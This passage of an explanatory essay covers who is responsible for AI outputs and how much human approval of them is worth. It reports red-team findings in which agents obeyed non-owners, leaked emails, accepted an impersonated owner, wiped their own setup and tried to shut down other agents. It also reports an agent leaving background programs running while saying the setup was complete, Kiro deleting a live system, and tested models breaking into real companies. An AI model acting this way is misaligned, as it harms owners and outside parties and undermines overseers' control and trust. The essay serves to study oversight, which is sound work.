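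A deployer may also be unable to see what a system can and can't do. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When researchers asked it about the 20-year sentence of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, the reply broke off with "An unknown error occurred". The researchers blame interference by the model's supplier. Access can be hidden as well as restrictions. When a researcher asked another agent, Ash, to keep checking a file, it started two background programs on its owner's server with no condition for stopping, and reported that the setup was complete. The owner had allowed Ash to run commands, but would have had to inspect the server to find out that the programs were still running.

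### Agents that obey other people

The Downstream Principle is hardest to apply when an agent uses its owner's permissions for somebody else. Shapira and colleagues studied this by giving six agents email accounts, a chat server, storage and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had no restrictions on their tools and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Each had an owner who controlled its settings. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

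The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look obviously harmful. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and got an agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed the number and bank details when asked for the full email that contained them.

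Impersonation gave an outsider even more control. A researcher changed his display name on the chat server to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash compared the permanent user IDs and refused. In a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier conversation, it accepted him as the owner. It then deleted its memory and configuration files and gave him administrative access.

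Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could edit the document online, and he later added invented holidays with special rules. The rules for "Agents' Security Test Day" required Ash to try to make other agents shut down, and it tried. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it shared the link with another agent without being asked. This is Hardy's problem again, except that the outsider could keep changing the request after the deputy had accepted it.

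The study shows that these failures can happen but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, for which one example is enough, and they chose to give the agents unrestricted access. The agents also resisted many attacks. One refused more than a dozen variations on fake system commands and authority tags, as well as instructions hidden in code or images. Another refused to forge the sender of an email. But the refusals were inconsistent. When a researcher asked the two Claude agents to move a file, one refused and the other complied, although both had the same model and owner. An owner therefore can't rely on a model's caution in place of permission settings.

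The researchers ask who was at fault in one case and leave the question open. A woman emailed a secret to Ash, an AI agent she didn't own, and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she pressed it several times and approved the step, it wiped its own email setup. The owner had to reinstall the setup, and the message remained on the email company's server. Those who might be at fault are the woman, the agent, the owner, who set no access controls, the developers of the agent software, and the supplier of the model.

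On Burgess's account, the owner is mainly responsible, because he gave Ash the power to wipe the setup and put Ash where strangers could talk to it. But he meant Ash to use that power for him. OpenClaw's instructions to the model identify the owner, but the model cannot reliably check whether a message comes from him. The owner could have given Ash less access, but the product offered no reliable way to limit access to his own requests. Whoever designed the product is partly responsible for that.

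### The Kiro outage

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, in mid-December 2025 started a public argument about whether permissions or AI had caused it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the *Financial Times* account, which drew on four people familiar with the matter. In that account, engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

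According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer running them and gave them the same permissions. Wang and colleagues describe Kiro as bypassing the two-person sign-off, but the newspaper reports that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval in this case, although AWS would normally require it.

Several employees told the newspaper about a second incident, which involved Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

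Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that the problem, which came from a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. It added that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, AWS also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it can take.

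In its published statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder also reports a narrower denial from Amazon, that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service".

Amazon is right that a narrower role would have blocked the deletion, whether a person or an agent attempted it. The newspaper's sources also can't show that agents cause more outages than engineers do, because two incidents are too few to establish a rate. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

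Access controls explain why the deletion was possible, but not why Kiro deleted a live environment instead of making a smaller repair, or whether an engineer with the same permissions would have done the same. TechTarget notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon also said that Kiro requests approval by default, but not whether the engineer approved the deletion or somebody had turned the request off, which would be a different mistake.

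"User error" also doesn't identify which user was at fault. If the engineer had more permissions than expected, whoever set up or reviewed the role shares the fault, as does whoever decided that an agent should inherit an engineer's full access. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% of its developers to use Kiro weekly and tracked adoption closely. An engineer who gave Kiro the job was doing roughly what management had encouraged.

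Amazon's response supports the same conclusion. The company introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Decoder finds these measures hard to reconcile with simple user error. They are consistent with the explanation about access controls, but those controls are the company's responsibility rather than one engineer's. Since Amazon built Kiro, ran it and employed the engineer, blaming "AI" or "user error" made little difference to which organisation was responsible, though it mattered more for Amazon's reputation as a seller of Kiro.

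The same argument came up in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that this reference had disappeared before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon maintained that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI, but conceded that its systems had let a user error affect more than it should have.

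AWS has since begun to give agents their own permissions. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) describes a December 2026 preview of individual identities for agents, with spending limits and rule checks. An agent with its own identity can have fewer permissions than the engineer who runs it, but someone still has to choose those permissions.

### Meta and Irregular

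Amazon attributed its outage to a permission that somebody inside the company had set wrongly. In August 2026, Meta gave a similar explanation for a break-in by one of its models, but blamed another company for the mistake. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, was taking a cybersecurity test run by Irregular, an independent testing firm. Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" accidentally gave the model internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in an outside company's service. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* relays a report that the model also altered the victim's internal environment.

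Irregular didn't dispute that the environment was at fault. It said this was the same issue Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and that there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That is reassuring about the model's abilities but not about the test, which gave the model no barrier to overcome.

Anthropic described the same problem differently, writing that its models had internet access "due to a misunderstanding between our evaluation partner and us". This wording allows for the possibility that Anthropic should have asked or checked, while Meta's wording attributes the mistake to Irregular alone. Neither company published enough at the time for an outsider to judge which description was fairer, though Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

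Meta has a reasonable defence. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that a company buying such a test depends on infrastructure it often can't control. If Meta had no way to see the open connection, it can't have knowingly accepted it. But Meta chose the testing firm and supplied a model whose hacking skills it wanted to measure. It could have asked for proof that the test environment was isolated, or monitored the runs itself. Meta learned of the break-in from Irregular, which suggests that any monitoring Meta did had missed it.

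As with Kiro, the misconfiguration doesn't explain what the model did with its access. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) attributes the year's testing failures to faulty environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, rather than to models outsmarting the people overseeing them. This is persuasive about prevention, since closing the internet connection would have stopped every model. But the models behaved differently once they were online. An internal Anthropic research model stopped when it worked out that the company it had broken into was real, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. Meta didn't say in its brief statement whether Muse Spark 1.1 had any sign that its target was real.

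Irregular published a report on the failures on 14 August, but according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), the report does not include the total number of tests that ended in an attack on a real system. Probably only Irregular could supply that number, because each of its customers sees only its own tests.

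## Human approval of model outputs

Even with a payment cap, the invoice company relies on its clerk to catch the larger errors. A more cautious company might drop the cap and have the clerk approve every payment.

Requiring a person to approve a payment is meant to stop errors before money moves and to make that person responsible for the decision. It can appear to assign responsibility even when it fails to stop errors. A clerk who approves everything stops no errors, but the record still shows the clerk's name beside every payment.

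### What an approver needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It judges effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To intervene usefully, an overseer must understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to act on it. The organisation also has to provide time, resources and clear responsibilities.

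For the invoice clerk, this requires five conditions. The clerk needs *time*. At 20,000 invoices a year, about 80 arrive each working day, and checking each for two minutes takes two hours and forty minutes. The clerk needs *information*, such as the original invoice, the order and the delivery record. The clerk also needs *skill*, which includes knowing what suppliers usually charge and which mistakes the assistant usually makes. The clerk needs *authority to refuse*, so that a payment stops when the clerk rejects it. Finally, there must be *no penalty* for refusing. If the company assesses the clerk on invoices cleared per hour, every refusal lowers the clerk's score.

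Human approval also depends on the organisation's culture, which is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the software. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) list "no bad news" cultures and relentless rush work among the preconditions of disaster. They want organisations to accept and reward "curmudgeons", people who are persistently critical. Their cases include a space shuttle explosion and a financial crisis rather than approval screens, but a clerk who holds up a payment is also bringing bad news.

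### The invoice example with a clerk

Suppose the clerk catches 90% of the assistant's errors. Of the 20 wrong payments a year, two get through, and the company loses 2 × 4,000 = 8,000 euros instead of 80,000. The company then gives the same clerk the approvals of two other departments. The assistant still makes 20 errors, but the clerk has less time for each invoice and catches only 40% of them. Twelve wrong payments get through, and the loss rises to 48,000 euros. (Both catch rates are invented.)

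Both cases have the same model, permissions and approval rule. An auditor who checked only that somebody had approved each payment would find nothing wrong in either.

Sending the clerk fewer invoices can be safer. Suppose the company brings back the 500-euro cap, and the clerk then has few enough small invoices to check that the catch rate returns to 90%. In the earlier case of nineteen errors worth 500 euros each and one worth 70,500, the assistant pays out 9,500 euros on the small errors. The clerk has a one-in-ten chance of missing the large one, which adds an expected loss of 7,050 euros. The expected total of 16,550 euros is about a third of what the company loses when every invoice goes to an overloaded clerk.

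### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, but some of the clearest measurements come from medicine, where they can plant errors in cases with a known answer.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

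A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training in AI protects doctors from being misled by its errors. Its 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average and the rest scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

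NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger. But the comparison group received correct advice on every case, and no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than believing bad advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then let them revise their answers after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Comparing the doctors' answers before and after separated the model's help from its harm. Over 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

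The harm occurred mostly when doctors thought a cited source supported the model's wrong answer. In 48 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the cited sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the cause could run the other way, because a doctor who already finds the model's answer convincing may read its sources more generously. Still, the result matters for the design of approval screens, because a label such as "matched to order" beside a wrong payment could make the clerk less likely to stop it.

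Other studies found much weaker effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured automation bias in about 7% of cases when AI gave advice on pathology. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, although the sample may have been too small to tell. The paper suggests that time pressure did make the resulting errors more severe. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary clinical practice, compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. It found no sign that doctors had adopted the chatbot's assessments. But the trial tested for systematic changes in the notes, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error.

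The invoice company can't assume that its clerk would match the catch rates in these results. In the two experiments with planted errors, 30% to 50% of the later or altered recommendations were wrong, which gave an alert participant good reason to be suspicious. The clerk sees one wrong invoice in a thousand, or about one every two and a half weeks, and errors that rare are probably harder to catch.

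The design of the approval step can help people catch model errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light would help little when all the models make the same mistake.

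### Approval fatigue

Coding agents can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. *Approval fatigue* sets in when people face so many requests that they stop reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, which suggests that they pay more attention to an occasional question about the work as a whole, although they may also reject a safe plan because they dislike it. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

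Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had answered 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer, which replaces most prompts in the product's "auto mode", blocked 89% of the same commands.

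The company used these results to justify making its own product the default, so independent replication would be valuable. The testers also worked in a practice environment where none of their own code was at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. But even if engineers caught three times as many dangerous commands when working on their own projects, they would still miss more than half.

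The detailed counts cast doubt on the common compromise of having an automated filter check each action first and a person approve whatever it lets through. The automated reviewer missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of those, so the two checks together would have caught 943 commands instead of 937. The person would have added very little safety, yet would have given final approval to the other 110. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, where there are fewer questions and the consequences are more serious.

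### Review when output doubles

Fatigue depends partly on workload, which management sets. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how review changed.

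| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers may have read carefully before some of those silent approvals, but the pattern is what one would expect if they had a fixed amount of attention.

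He and colleagues detected no damage from the thinner review. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the lost review had caught little, or automated review made up for it. Some harm may also have gone unrecorded, because He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They studied one company that was unusually keen on AI, and can't say how common the pattern is.

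*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed changes to open-source AI projects less often when the changes showed signs of AI use, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it.

If a defect gets through review at a company like this one, the record will include the reviewer's approval but not the fact that the company had doubled that reviewer's workload.

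### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who absorbs the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls lost their automatic protection against a stall, in which the wings stop producing enough lift. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings, and it started again when the pilot lowered the nose, even though that was the right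 thing to do. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The pilots made grave mistakes, and much of the public discussion centred on them. Elish argues that automation helped create the conditions for those mistakes. Because the autopilot flew the aircraft almost all the time, the pilots had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. They then had to take over without warning, when their instruments were least reliable.

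Elish also discusses the death of Elaine Herzberg. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. US accident investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking when its own system was driving, and that system gave Vasquez no useful warning. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

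Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and found that Uber's poor safety management, including its weak supervision of operators, contributed to the crash. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Unlike the pilots, Vasquez wasn't doing the job she had been given, so she was not just a scapegoat. But a person can be at fault and still take blame that belongs to others. Uber knew that people find it hard to stay alert while watching a machine that rarely requires them to act, and it relied on one person to do so for hours. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar pattern before Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, when the US car industry blamed crashes on reckless drivers.

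### Whom people blame

Earlier research gives good reason to expect people to blame the machine instead. Experiments found that people readily blame algorithms for errors, and psychologists have long known that people tend to shift blame away from themselves.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when a person and an AI system worked together. Across four online studies, about 1,800 participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. For some participants the team was two people, and for others it was a person and an AI system. Nothing in the story indicated which member had caused the mistake. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers assigning more to the person.

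The person received between 7 and 14 points more when the teammate was an AI system. In one of the studies, when participants judged somebody else, the average was 64.1 with an AI teammate and 55.1 with a human one. The effect also appeared when participants imagined being the person. Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see the AI system as less free to choose what it does. In the study that tested this explanation, perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect.

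This result has limits. In the first study, participants with an AI teammate assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the machine, giving themselves an average of 47.8 points. They assigned even more to a human colleague. Participants couldn't blame the bank or the developer, because the scale only divided responsibility between them and their teammate. The researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance, and participants only read about a mistake, which differs from facing an angry customer or manager.

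An approver with no real alternative may feel differently. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos of an autonomous delivery drone and chose an action whenever it ran into trouble. The screen showed six actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, disabling any others as unsafe. Participants could also reject them all. In the last round, every action led to a crash.

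People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. It made no difference whether people had two, four or six. Those with one action also felt that they had less influence over the outcome and less knowledge of the situation. They didn't hold the AI system's developer more responsible to make up for it. (The paper is inconsistent about the AI system itself. Its abstract reports no change in how responsible people thought the system was, but its results include a significant difference between one action and six.)

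An invoice screen with an "approve" button and a discouraged "reject" button is close to the one-action case. Very few of the drone overseers rejected everything, probably because doing so couldn't save the drone. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that a clerk with no meaningful choice may feel little responsibility for an approval, while people outside the company assume that the clerk was in charge because the other party was only a machine. Nobody has yet tested both effects in one experiment.

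### Does requiring a human make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors or deciding when to overrule it. He also argued that the policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. This reassures the public without improving the algorithm, and it shifts responsibility from the agency and the vendor to frontline staff.

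Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review its case. The burden of proof would then fall on the agency instead of the person reviewing the algorithm's output, though Green didn't want to remove people from decisions.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of the diagnosis. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they lack the means to prevent. But they treat this as a reason to design oversight better, especially since the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. They suggest several layers of oversight, so that the person checking each output isn't the only safeguard. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a system designer watches for declining accuracy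 across many cases, and a compliance officer can demand that the model be retrained. At the invoice company, someone other than the clerk would track which errors got through and have the power to reduce the clerk's workload.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that when an agent takes many small steps, approving each one defeats the purpose of using it. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Approving every reply would save her little time, but if she only looks at overall patterns, she may notice a breach of confidentiality too late. They propose that before the agent starts, she set rules, limits and conditions under which it must consult her, then inspect what it did and revise the rules. For the invoice company, single-use payment rights would be one such limit, and the clerk would check only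 new bank accounts and unusual sums. The proposal is philosophical and has not been tested, and it works only if the agent follows the rules or other software enforces them.

The medical trials support the view that oversight can work. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors did better overall with a language model's help, and a simple warning signal improved the scores of doctors who received flawed advice. But an organisation can't use these results to answer Green's criticism unless it measures its own approval step. It could plant known errors and count how many its approvers catch, much as Anthropic did. Without such a measurement, it has no basis for telling the public that its approvers make the system safe.

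### When an approver can fairly take the blame

Faas and colleagues hold overseers morally responsible only if they contributed causally to the harm and understood enough about the situation. An approver nearly always meets the causal condition in a minimal sense, because a payment, for example, doesn't go out until someone approves it. That isn't enough if a refusal would have changed nothing, for instance because a manager routinely overrides refusals.

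Suppose the clerk has the original invoice on screen, has a manageable workload and has refused approvals before without anyone holding it against them. The invoice shows 1,400 euros and the draft shows 14,000. If the clerk approves the draft without looking, it is fair to blame the clerk, but not if the screen showed only a list of totals or the supplier had forged a delivery note well enough to fool any careful reader.

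Overload is the hardest case, because the clerk could have caught any single error by spending more time on that invoice, but couldn't spend more time on all of them. Planted errors help here too, by showing how often careful clerks with the same screen and workload catch a certain kind of error. If most of them catch it, missing it through inattention is a personal failing. If hardly any do, as with Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the step and set the workload. A clerk who sees that the checks have become meaningless should still say so, but only if the company has made it safe to speak up.

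The company has to answer for the loss even when the clerk is at fault. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever puts an agent to work must answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because that party had the chance to take precautions. In the invoice example, the company chose both the assistant and the check on it. If it plans for a catch rate of 90%, it has accepted that about two wrong payments a year will get through, and it can't treat each one as misconduct by the clerk.

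## Institutions that treat an output as a decision

At the invoice company, a clerk sees the larger drafts before any money is sent. In many institutions nobody has that job, and the first person to examine an output closely is the person it harms. By then, the institution's rules may have made the estimate binding.

Four kinds of rule can lead an institution to treat an output as a decision. Under default acceptance, an output takes effect unless somebody objects in time. A target for agreeing with the system discourages staff from overriding an output they doubt. An evidence rule can require courts to presume that the output is right. An appeal process can require the affected person to prove the output wrong, often without access to the data behind it.

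Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to look for overpayments among 100,000 recipients, of whom it has overpaid 1,000. The model flags 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which makes 900 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones. If the agency uses the flags only to choose whom to investigate, the wrong ones waste staff time. With the same model and the same error rate, the agency could save that time by billing every flagged person and leaving them to disprove the debt. If one in five of the wrongly flagged people manages to do so, the other 3,960 are left with bills for money they don't owe.

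### When producing a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells credit scores to banks, landlords and phone companies. A score estimates how likely a person is to pay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading European ruling on who is responsible for such a score.

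A lender had turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts. Hesse's state data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

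Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the credit score and that the bank made the decision. On that view, if a bank employee also looked at the application, there might have been no solely automated decision.

The first of the three conditions the CJEU examined in Article 22 is that there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the term, but the article covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The court held that the term was broad enough to include the result of calculating somebody's creditworthiness.

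The second condition, solely automated processing, was easy to meet because nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The court applied this condition to how SCHUFA produced the score, so a bank employee's later actions didn't matter at this step.

The third condition is a significant effect, and here the bank's behaviour did matter. The Wiesbaden court had asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, and had found that the bank refused almost all consumers who applied for a loan with a low score. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit.

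The court also gave a practical reason. People subject to automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't demand that information from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision, and the bank generally wouldn't have it to provide.

Because such a score is a decision, the law prohibits producing it unless a contract between the person and the company making the decision requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the score is produced on the basis of contract or consent, the person can contest the result, give their view and ask for a human to intervene.

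The ruling extends responsibility to the party that produced the output, while the bank remains responsible too. This is close to the reverse of Burgess's Downstream Principle, under which whoever accepts an output makes the final choice. The CJEU looked at how much choice the bank actually exercised, and a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score has in effect left the decision to SCHUFA.

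As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about lenders. Oddly, SCHUFA could send two banks the same score, calculated in the same way, and be making a decision in one case but not the other. It could also become subject to Article 22 because a customer changed its lending policy. This seems fair in SCHUFA's case, since it sells scores for this purpose and can ask its customers how they use them. It would be harder on a developer if someone used its general-purpose model to rank loan applicants without the developer's knowledge.

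The reasoning also applies beyond credit. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg* (2023), the city's data protection commissioner said on the day of the ruling that AI systems, like credit agencies, often prepare the basis for decisions that others make.

### How strongly a lender must rely on the score

The CJEU left national courts to decide whether a score had played a determining role in a given case. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts soon disagreed about what a consumer had to prove. The regional court in Leipzig thought an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough. The court in Bamberg inferred decisive influence from the score's commercial use and from banks' letters, and awarded 1,000 euros in damages.

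The court in Bayreuth presumed that a score companies pay for influences what they do, and it left SCHUFA to prove otherwise. LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) describes the scoring as a mass computer calculation without human intervention, with weights that SCHUFA kept secret even from people who asked for their data. SCHUFA failed to rebut the presumption, and the court awarded the claimant 3,000 euros for several violations. SCHUFA announced appeals against all three judgments.

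Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich were stricter and required specific proof that the score had determined the individual refusal. Under the headnotes to the Nuremberg ruling, published as *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), it is not enough that the score might have influenced the decision. These courts pointed to lending rules that require banks to also consider income, assets and other factors. That is a reasonable legal point, but the rules don't prove that a bank followed them, and a rejected applicant can't see the bank's files.

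In October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, ruled on four cases in which the appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to reveal how it weighted its criteria. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the BGH overturned those judgments because the Dresden court hadn't established whether the claimants had suffered a disadvantage connected with the score. But the BGH also made that connection much easier to prove. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026), claimants need only show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that a refusal followed soon afterwards. The courts will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA proves otherwise.

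The lawyer Beata Hubrig, in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule. She describes the earlier situation as organised irresponsibility, in which the bank sent the rejected customer to SCHUFA and SCHUFA sent them back to the bank. Timing is weak evidence of cause, since a bank may have refused because of a low income it learned about the same day. The presumption still makes sense because SCHUFA can arrange to learn why its customers refuse people, while the people refused usually can't find out.

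Hubrig objects that people can find out how the system weighs the criteria only after being turned away. Martin Baumann of the privacy group noyb makes the same complaint in Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa*, and thinks the practice gradually erodes the right to information. Consumers can still request a copy of the data SCHUFA holds about them, which helps if an entry is wrong but not if the model weighs correct data badly.

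It is uncertain how far a new German provision on scoring, in force from 20 November 2026, will change this. Reuters reports that it obliges SCHUFA to explain its methods whether or not a contract has fallen through. *Verbraucher aufgepasst* (2026) says the duty applies where a score decisively influences a company's decision, and Hubrig expects that threshold to cause the same trouble as before.

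Austria has applied the CJEU's ruling more directly. A consumer who applied online to an energy supplier complained to the data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), about the supplier and KSV1870, the credit agency that scored him. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating and transmitting his scores for automated decisions unless he consented. In a separate case, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), repeated that a score counts as a decision if it substantially guides a third party's actions. The appeal had asked whether it could be enough that a company had "somehow, somewhere, sometime perhaps" contributed to an automated decision.

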